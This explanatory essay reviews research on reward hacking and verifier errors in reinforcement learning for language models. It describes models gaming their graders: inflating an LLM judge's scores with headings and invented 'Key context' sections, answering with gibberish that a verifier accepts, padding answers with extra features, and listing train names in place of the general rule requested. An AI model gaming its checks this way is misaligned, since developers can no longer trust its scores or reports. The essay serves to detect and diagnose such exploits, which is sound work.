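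The choice of extraction method also affects comparisons between published results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that this choice can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points. The survey also cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

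### Rescoring models trained on school maths

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, compared models that differed only in their rewards. They had a language model write 50 candidate reward functions and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each one on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Every run also included two fixed rewards worth up to 5 points in total for tags and a third worth up to 3 for a right answer. They then combined the best candidates and tested the resulting models on 1,319 questions, first with strict extraction and then with a flexible fallback for answers outside the tags.

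| Rewards added to the fixed three | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Three highest-ranked rewards | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Five highest-ranked rewards | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Five rewards, one from each round of the search | 66.0% | 67.3% |

Under strict extraction, the model trained with three added rewards scores 7.5 points below the best model, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Under flexible extraction, it matches the others. It solved the problems equally well but often put the answer in the wrong place. A developer who had only the strict scores would have concluded that larger combinations of rewards taught better reasoning.

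The search itself had the same blind spot. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by F1, a measure that they chose to balance correctness against format. In their setup every question counts as right, wrong or unreadable, so with strict accuracy $a$ the measure reduces to

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

$F_1$ always rises with strict accuracy, $a$, so ranking candidates by $F_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $a$. A candidate could win by improving the tags alone.

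The largest gain in the study remains unexplained. The model reached a strict accuracy of 43.8 percent with only the three fixed rewards, 22 points below the best combination. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't rescore that run. If the model misplaced as many right answers there as in the run with three added rewards, better layout would account for about 9 of the 22 points, but the model could have misplaced many more or hardly any.

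### Gains from a coin toss

Flexible scoring can show that a model gives more right answers, but not that the reward taught it anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using GRPO with five different rewards. Only the reward, which was always 1 or 0, changed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives its gain under each reward.

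| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 attempts by the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any box with something in it | 13.8 |

The format reward in the last row produced almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers, although it did not depend on correctness. Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a larger gain than the format reward, so a gain of this size doesn't show that the rewarded property, in this case layout, was useful.

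The Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, often gained little from the format, random and wrong-answer rewards, and some became less accurate. One OLMo model got worse when trained on the format reward alone. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing new rewards on several model families. Few researchers do so. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

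The coin toss is puzzling because a simple theory predicts that it should teach nothing. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ the probability that a right answer earns none. If these errors are random, the learning signal is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

For a coin toss, both probabilities are one half and $J$ is zero, so something other than the reward must have pushed the model towards right answers.

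### Habits, layout, leaked tests and clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 percent of its responses, although it could not run it and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9 percent of the responses with code and 28.0 percent of those without. After training on the format reward, it used code on 466 of the 500 problems, up from 325.

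Shao and colleagues also changed Qwen's habit of using Python directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, it no longer improved Qwen's accuracy. This fits their explanation, but the changed reward also discouraged Qwen's most accurate way of working, and the resulting loss in accuracy could have cancelled out a gain from better layout.

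Better layout is an obvious possible explanation for the format reward's gains, because it rewards putting the answer in the box where maths graders usually look. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that he had come to see much small-scale open work on RLVR as "to some extent about formatting". The starting score is also unusually easy to raise. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points on MATH-500 compared with its default prompt. This gain was larger than the format reward's, and it cannot have come from learned reasoning, since no training took place. It could still reflect either better layout or a better way of working through the problems.

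Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and the model could fill in the rest for 54.6 percent of them. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 percent. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The random reward may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers responsible for this switch to memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and better reasoning could produce the same change.

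The remaining explanation involves clipping, GRPO's cap on how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so the cap never stops an upward push. But it stops downward pushes once the probability reaches 0.72. Under a random reward, upward and downward pushes are equally common, so this asymmetry leaves a net push towards tokens the model already prefers, which raises accuracy if those tokens belong to a good habit.

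Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three different ways. The random reward then gave no reliable improvement, although single runs could rise or fall by chance. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented in 2026, gives clipping as its main explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They find that clipping under random rewards makes the model's output more predictable, but that this alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also offer a model of how such rewards can help when leaked test data play no role. Gupta and Joshi report that Chen and colleagues find the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and also observe gains in models outside the Qwen family.

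Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the studies agree that the model's existing habits can matter more than the reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. Clipping also matters less for a format reward than for a reward assigned by coin toss, because the format check separates responses into two groups and pushes the model towards one of them with or without clipping.

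Existing habits and better reasoning can also overlap. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained on correct answers. Training changed the preferred next token at only about 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the new choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens. They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model already knows and teaches no new abilities.

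The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. If a solution depends on ten such choices, and the base model would make each of them with a probability of 0.2, it would make all ten about once in ten million attempts. A model that now makes them reliably has improved in practice, even if the base model could already produce each token. To find out whether a format reward improved reasoning, a developer should therefore check whether the model solves more new problems under flexible extraction, and compare the gain with that from a random reward.

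### Training on format and length without answers

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems without using correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Their format reward is 1 if the response has the right form, including an answer that a maths library can parse. With this reward alone, accuracy rose as fast during the first 15 steps as it did with a reward for correct answers, and this early phase accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement. Accuracy then stayed flat for the rest of the run, which lasted more than 100 steps.

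To get past this plateau, they added a reward for length. Let $x$ be the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum. With the turning point at one half, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1-2(2x-1)^2 & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can never have a positive total. A well-formed guess that uses 5 percent of the allowed length scores 1.19, compared with 2 for a well-formed response of the ideal length. This difference encourages the model to keep writing out its work, but filler of the same length would score just as high.

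The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The Llama model had received extra training between its original pretraining and this experiment.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
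| Mistral-7B variant | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Xin and colleagues call format and length surrogate signals because both tend to correlate with correctness. An answer must be readable to be correct, though readability alone isn't enough. Very short responses often lack steps, and very long ones often ramble. They compare the base model to a well-prepared student with poor working habits. Qwen2.5-Math often finds the right answer in at least one of 64 attempts but much less often in a single attempt, so a reward can help the model produce good attempts more consistently without supplying new knowledge.

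Their data support this view better for some models than for others. For the smaller Qwen model, rewarding format alone produced 91 percent of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. For the Llama and Mistral variants, it produced 59 and 44 percent. The DeepSeek model's gain probably came entirely from better layout. Before training, the model failed 99 percent of MATH-500, and a model built for mathematics is unlikely to fail that many problems for lack of mathematical ability. Rewarding format alone also improved it as much as rewarding correct answers did.

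The claim that training on surrogate signals can beat training on correct answers has weaker support. The 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an unweighted average over three tests. One of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and the lead there is two problems. Those two problems account for more than half of the average lead.

Xin and colleagues also tested explanations from the previous debate. Their method still produced considerable gains on newer benchmarks, including AIME 2025, so leaked test questions can't explain all of the gains. With clipping switched off, the smaller Qwen model still averaged 55.0 percent. They don't separate the effects of layout and reasoning in the first 15 training steps. Scoring the untrained model with flexible extraction would do that, because it would count any correct answers the model already gave in a form the grader couldn't read.

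### A format reward that ruined accuracy

The small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct also included a run with a format reward alone, which had the opposite result. The share of responses with answer tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, after which 0.968 of the responses had tags and accuracy was 0.060. The accuracy figures use the last number in the response, so strict extraction can't have caused the fall.

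The author attributes the collapse to saturation. Once every response has tags, the format reward cancels out and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. But by then the format reward has also stopped changing the model. Saturation can therefore explain why accuracy didn't recover, but not why it fell during the first 20 steps, when rewards still differed between responses.

The increase in tagged responses isn't a sufficient explanation either. At the start of the author's run with the strict reward, 41.7 percent of responses had tags and 10.0 percent had the right number inside them, so about 24 percent of the tagged responses were correct. If training had only made tagged responses more frequent, their accuracy would have stayed close to 24 percent. Training must have favoured a kind of tagged response that was rarely right. The most likely candidate is a quick guess between tags, since a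 model that skips the working has fewer chances to run out of space or omit the tags.

This also suggests why Xin and colleagues got such different results from a similar reward. A format reward strengthens whatever the model does when it produces the format. A larger model trained for mathematics usually works through a problem before it writes a boxed answer, so rewarding the box also strengthens the working. In a very small model, the link between the box and the working may be weak. The experiment was one run evaluated on 50 problems, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

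### Whether an omitted term counts as hacking

The author calls the collapse reward hacking. One could object that the model did what it was rewarded for, which was to put tags in every response, and that the fault was the author's for not also rewarding right answers. Gupta and Joshi make a related distinction between verifier error, where the check returns the wrong result, and specification error, where it measures the wrong thing. A better verifier fixes only the first, so it would not have helped here, because the check detected the tags correctly.

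However, every model that hacks a reward does what earns the reward. The racing boat did hit its targets, and the bicycle did approach its goal on part of each circle. The boat's reward also left out finishing the race, and the bicycle's left out the progress lost when riding away. If an omission ruled out reward hacking, these standard examples would no longer count. Leaving out a term is one way developers create a reward that a model can hack.

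The formal definitions lead to different verdicts. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the two rewards conflict if R* is accuracy, because the training reward rose while accuracy fell. Format compliance rose 56 percentage points and accuracy fell 20, so the conflict would disappear only if the author valued tags on every response at more than about 36 percentage points of accuracy. That is implausible, because the author had expected accuracy to stay stable.

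The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also requires the training reward to correlate with R* before training. In the strict run, about 24 percent of tagged responses were right, compared with about 28 percent of untagged ones. The difference is small and the strict rule can miss some right answers, but there is no sign of a positive correlation. By this definition, the format reward was never a reasonable stand-in for accuracy, and the collapse simply resulted from training on the wrong target.

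However, the model didn't exploit the format reward itself. The author's prompt asked for tags to mark the final answer, and tags around a bad guess still do that, as with the boxed guesses discussed earlier. "Reward hacking" fairly describes the whole run if the author wanted a model that solves maths problems, but it is misleading if it suggests a loophole in the tag check.

A stricter tag check would have changed nothing, because the responses already met the requirement. In another run, the author added the missing accuracy reward, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. The share of tagged responses then rose from 0.390 to 0.838, and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325, close to the 0.335 the model reached when accuracy was its only reward.

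## Testing a suspicious training run

The small model that learned its tags and lost its accuracy was easy to diagnose, because its author measured accuracy separately from the reward. Diagnosis is harder when the reward is itself meant to measure accuracy and the verifier that assigns it may be wrong. A developer who suspects such a run can take six steps:

1. Notice the anomaly, such as a sudden jump or a gain that similar runs don't show.
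2. Score the same responses by a standard that is independent of the reward.
3. Grade the same responses several times, to see whether the scorer is merely noisy.
4. Find out which features of the responses changed when the reward rose.
5. Alter one of these features while keeping the content fixed, and see whether the score moves.
6. Remove or replace the suspected reward term and train again.

Only the last step needs a new training run. The others work on saved responses and cost little by comparison.

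### A jump near step 400

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case that goes through most of these steps. Su's team wanted to train models to decline questions they couldn't answer. They trained each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. One mixture used only HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. The LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each response with the reference answer, following a long grading prompt from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A response earned 1 if GPT-4o called it correct and 0 otherwise, and nothing in the reward concerned layout.

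Qwen3-4B, trained on this mixture, scored around 5 percent for about 400 steps on SimpleQA, whose questions weren't part of the training. Within a few hundred more steps, the score rose to around 95 percent. On HotpotQA, it rose from around 30 to around 95 percent. This didn't happen in any of the other 15 runs.

A sudden jump isn't proof of hacking. The models that had to put a box inside answer tags also learned the full layout suddenly, after a long plateau. But this jump is implausible because SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, and practice on HotpotQA doesn't give a small model the facts it lacks.

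### Right answers by another standard

That suspicion draws on knowledge from outside the training run, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some outside information is necessary. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. It assigns the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are right or some are wrong, so training proceeds in the same way, and the record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients has the same distribution. An alarm that depends only on this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases. Checking even some accepted responses against the truth helps, but logging more data from the same verifier doesn't.

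Su's independent standard was a text match, which checks whether a response contains the reference answer or its significant words. The table gives the end-of-training results for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Model and training | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, one of the mixtures with maths | 4.7% | 10.0% |
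| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The judge accepted 47 responses from the suspicious model, of which 40 didn't contain the reference answer and 7 did. The untrained model also had 7 that passed both checks, so on this sample the whole gain consists of responses without the reference answer. On HotpotQA the judge accepted 50.7 percent of the suspicious model's responses, and 16.0 percent contained the reference.

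The 31.3 percent in this sample is far below the 95 percent on the training curve. Su calls the sample a cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Text matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and it accepts responses that mention the right name but settle on another, much as the loosest extraction rule did with numbers. The suspicious model's longer responses gave it more chances of an accidental match, but it still had no more matches than the untrained model. A person could settle the matter by reading the 40 disputed responses.

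A larger run may produce too many rewarded responses to read. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest looking first for wrong answers that are rewarded on many problems. They trained a very small language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. They kept the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 percent of the rewarded responses were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16 percent, although the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent.

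The difference arises because all the problems share the model's parameters. If a wrong answer earns reward on one problem and fails on the other 63, training lowers its probability 63 times. In the same study, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. An auditor should therefore start with wrong responses that earn reward on many different prompts. Headings and bullets could earn reward this widely, since a model can add them to any answer.

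### Chance and bias in the judge

GPT-4o's grading was somewhat random, so the high score might have been luck. Su had it grade the same SimpleQA responses five more times. The scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. On HotpotQA the standard deviation was 1.0. Across the two tests, 95 to 97 percent of responses received the same grade every time. Scores also vary by chance with the choice of questions, which regrading doesn't measure. With 150 questions, a score of 31.3 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. Neither kind of variation is large enough to explain a gap of 25 points.

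The check matters because a model can learn to trigger some verifier errors and not others. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it doesn't depend on what the response contains, and systematic if it depends on a property such as a keyword. In an experiment they describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent when the verifier made no errors. When the trigger was starting the response with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model never learned to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

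Stable grades rule out luck, but they don't show that the judge is right. A biased judge gives stable grades too.

### Changing the layout and keeping the answer

The suspicious model's responses differed from those in every other run. On HotpotQA, 59 percent of them had headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run. 55 percent had a section called "Key context" with made-up content, compared with at most 13 percent elsewhere. The responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullets.

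Such a comparison only shows that the features and the reward rose together. To find out whether a feature causes the higher score, a developer can add or remove it and have the judge grade the response again. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the principle as a formula. Let $x$ be a question with its answer, $s(x)$ the judge's score and $T$ an edit that preserves the answer's facts and logic. An unbiased judge satisfies

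$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)].$$

Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing responses without changing the answers, then had the same judge grade the edited responses. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the editor.

| Qwen3-4B | Test | Original | Edited by GPT-4o | Edited by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixture with maths | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
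| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixture with maths | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's edits raised the ordinary models' scores by 7 to 13 points, and GPT-5's raised them by 12 to 17. The edits were supposed to leave the answers unchanged, so this is good evidence that layout affected the grades. Su adds that the suspicious model barely gained because its style already suited the judge almost perfectly. Three of the model's four results fit that explanation, but GPT-4o's edits raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points.

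Layout may also be only part of the exploit. GPT-4o's edits raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score from 5.3 to 17.3 percent, which is 12 of the 26 points separating it from the suspicious model. The rest could come from length, from a style that suits the judge better, or from the "Key context" sections. Su says none of these features changes the factual content, but made-up context adds claims that appear to support the answer, and those claims might lead a judge to accept a wrong answer.

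A developer could separate these possibilities by deleting only the headings from the suspicious model's own responses, then only the invented context, and comparing how much the score drops each time. Deletion is also safer than rewriting, because a language model that adds headings may also correct a mistake. Repeating the text match after the edit would catch such corrections, but Su doesn't report doing so.

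A content-preserving edit can also show that a gain is partly real. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing the responses after training against this model removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, so that part depended on the wording. The remaining 57 percent survived, though another edit might have reduced it further.

### Bold text and lists in other judges

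Layout bias is common among the models that developers use to assign rewards. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a feature such as bold text from responses and asked preference models to choose between the original and edited versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text in 89.5 percent of cases and the one with a list in 76 percent, counting ties as half. Five of six openly released models favoured bold text, at rates from 77.5 to 99 percent.

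Very little data can create such a bias. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any lists, it favoured lists 51 percent of the time. The rate rose to 77.5 percent when they added examples in which the version with a list always won, even though these made up only 0.7 percent of the data. Language models trained with the biased reward models then used more lists and bold text.

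People also tend to prefer such responses, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. Part of this preference belongs in R* if developers want answers that users find pleasant to read, but none of it belongs in a reward for getting a fact right.

A judge's bias also depends on how it is used. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The bias score, which is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators chose markdown 57 percent of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 percent of the time.

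GPT-4o's low score in Soumik's study seems to contradict Su, who concludes that the model is systematically biased towards structured formatting. However, Soumik's judges compared two responses, while Su's graded a single response against a reference answer under a long prompt. Another study's score for the same model may not carry over, so a developer should test the judge with the prompt and kind of question used in training.

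### A new judge, but no controlled test

If the suspected term is a separate bonus, a developer can remove it and train again. In Su's run, the judge supplied the only reward, so the team had to replace it. The new judge's prompt has five lines of instructions, and the judge only has to decide whether the predicted answer and the reference mean the same thing. It also no longer chooses its verdict at random. Su's team has since trained many more models and hasn't seen the behaviour again.

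This is weak evidence that the new judge solved the problem, because the old one led to the exploit in only one run out of 16. If every later run still had a 1 in 16 chance of producing the exploit, 15 runs in a row would stay clean 38 percent of the time. It would take 47 clean runs to bring that below 5 percent. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were, and they differed from the original in model, data and prompt.

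A controlled test would repeat the suspicious configuration several times with each judge and change nothing else. One run per judge isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, even though all ten trained against the same judge and differed only in their random seeds. Before starting new runs, a developer could have the new judge grade the old responses. If it also accepts the 40 disputed ones, it isn't worth training with.

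Even without this test, the evidence for an exploit is strong. The developers wanted right answers, but the reward rose without more of them, and layout raised the grade even when the answer stayed the same. In effect, the judge's grades included a format reward that nobody had added. It is still unclear how much of that reward was for headings and how much was for invented context.

### Tracking an oracle during training

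Su compared the judge with the text match only at the end of training. A developer who does this at every checkpoint can also see when the two scores separate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method on maths problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. In their verifier, a program compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning the small model for this job made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses.

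They then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the responses, treating its grades as the truth. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close until about step 450. The training reward then surged, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The two scores didn't separate when they trained with the program alone, or with the small model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the verifier better at grading ordinary responses, but training led Qwen2.5-7B to produce other kinds.

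The comparison is only as reliable as the oracle. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on 1,000 responses, but those were ordinary responses, not the strange ones a model produces after it has found an exploit. GPT-4o was also the judge in Su's run. If the verifier and the oracle share a weakness, the model can exploit both, and the two curves will not diverge.

Average scores can also hide errors that cancel out. If the oracle's grades count as the truth, then

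$$\text{mean reward} - \text{mean oracle score} = P(\text{accepted, wrong}) - P(\text{rejected, right}).$$

Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers recognised only 86 percent of right answers on average. If half of all responses are right, such a verifier wrongly rejects 7 percent of the total. A model could then earn reward for wrong answers in another 7 percent of its responses, and the average reward would still match its true accuracy. Plotting false rejections and false acceptances separately keeps the two errors from cancelling out.

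A small gap may also just mean that the model hasn't found the weakness yet. The small verifier model showed no sign of hacking before fine-tuning. But when Huang and colleagues gave it empty symbols as answers, it accepted 23.6 percent of them.

### Wrong credits on a rubric

Many open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers can write a rubric for each prompt that lists weighted criteria, such as naming a drug's main side effect. They then reward a response according to the share of the total weight it earns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the model's newly earned reward is undeserved.

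They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three members of a panel of stronger language models reject the credit. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Suppose a model newly earns criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5. The rate is then 5 out of 10, or 50 percent.

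Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and computed the rate on 300 test prompts in each field. With the weak verifier GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, without an upward trend. A typical error was crediting a criterion that asked for two things when the response contained only one.

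The trend in this rate is more informative than its level. If a noisy verifier keeps reversing its verdict on a borderline criterion, some of its new credits will be wrong even when the model hasn't changed. The rate can also miss an exploit that has already succeeded, because a criterion that stays credited is no longer new. It is a cautious estimate, since it counts an error only when all three panel members agree. But agreement among three models is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

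The exploitation rate doesn't measure flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, model judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same judges rated overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4 percent. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. The model had learned to meet the criteria, much as the models in the instruction-following study learned to meet constraints and neglect the request.

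### The same answer to a renamed task

Unlike Su's reformatting test, which changes the response to a fixed task, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing keeps the response and changes the task in a way that shouldn't affect an honest solution. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) developed it in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* for puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of each train's cars and whether the train goes east or west, then has to write a general rule that explains the directions.

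Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model could also just list the directions, writing "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", without explaining them. A verifier that checks only each train's direction accepts both answers. The test renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and checks the same answer again. The rule about red cars still passes, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

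Helff and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed the first check but failed the second. GPT-5 gave 4 such answers, and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, but renaming exposes these too. One such rule is that a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by name.

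Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to RLVR because GPT-4o and the other models they class as trained without it gave no shortcut answers. This comparison is at most suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR gave no shortcut answers either. The deployed models that took the shortcut were gaming the task, since the prompt asked for a general rule.

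A training experiment links the behaviour to a reward. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. With the ordinary verifier, the scores from the two checks separated around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. Su's case lacks this kind of controlled comparison, though Helff and colleagues did only one run per verifier.

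The test catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train's full combination of colours and loads. That list would still pass the test after renaming, even though it contains no general pattern. The method also needs a change that breaks the shortcut but leaves a real solution intact, and for many tasks no such change exists. Renaming the variables in a maths problem, for example, doesn't expose a lucky guess at a number.

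### What an exact score reveals

All these checks rely on an imperfect or incomplete standard. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) therefore built a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features behind it. Its true score is high if it names the features that matter and few others.

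The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as the reward, and then with several degraded verifiers. They computed the exact score of every response. The model scored 0.731 on held-out cases before training.

| What the reward measured | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score (two runs) | 0.838, 0.905 | The model named fewer features |
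| Whether the named features suffice for the decision (two runs) | 0.667, 0.639 | The model padded its answers with extra features |
| Only the decision | 0.714 | The reward reached its maximum, and 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| The named features, each misread 15 percent of the time (two runs) | 0.678, 0.648 | Random errors weakened the signal |
| The exact score under an outdated set of rules (two runs) | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
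| The named features as read by an LLM judge | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The reward for sufficient features produced the clearest exploit. Naming extra features never makes a set insufficient, so the model named more and more. In one late response it named eight when three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, this verifier's score on the held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Huang and colleagues took the same kind of gap as a warning sign, and here a mistaken oracle can't explain it.

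But a gap between the reported reward and the true score isn't enough to diagnose hacking. The verifier with outdated rules reported rewards far below the true score, and the model still improved. That verifier scored responses too low but ranked most of them correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on how the scores of responses to the same prompt compare. The LLM judge overrated the model's responses at the start, which led Arunkumar and colleagues to expect hacking, but none followed.

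A low true score isn't enough to identify reward hacking either. Random misreadings also lowered it, but the reported reward fell as well, which doesn't happen when a model is exploiting a verifier. With the reward for the decision alone, the score fell only from 0.731 to 0.714, which looks almost harmless. The loss becomes clear only in comparison with the runs that used the exact reward, which averaged 0.871. A developer with enough resources should therefore train a control run with the best available reward.

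A verifier can also be tested before any training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured how often it scored the worse one higher. The reward for the decision alone scored the worse explanation higher half the time, no better than chance. The reward for sufficient features did so 21 percent of the time and tended to score explanations too high. These measurements and a short pilot run together indicated which kind of failure to expect.

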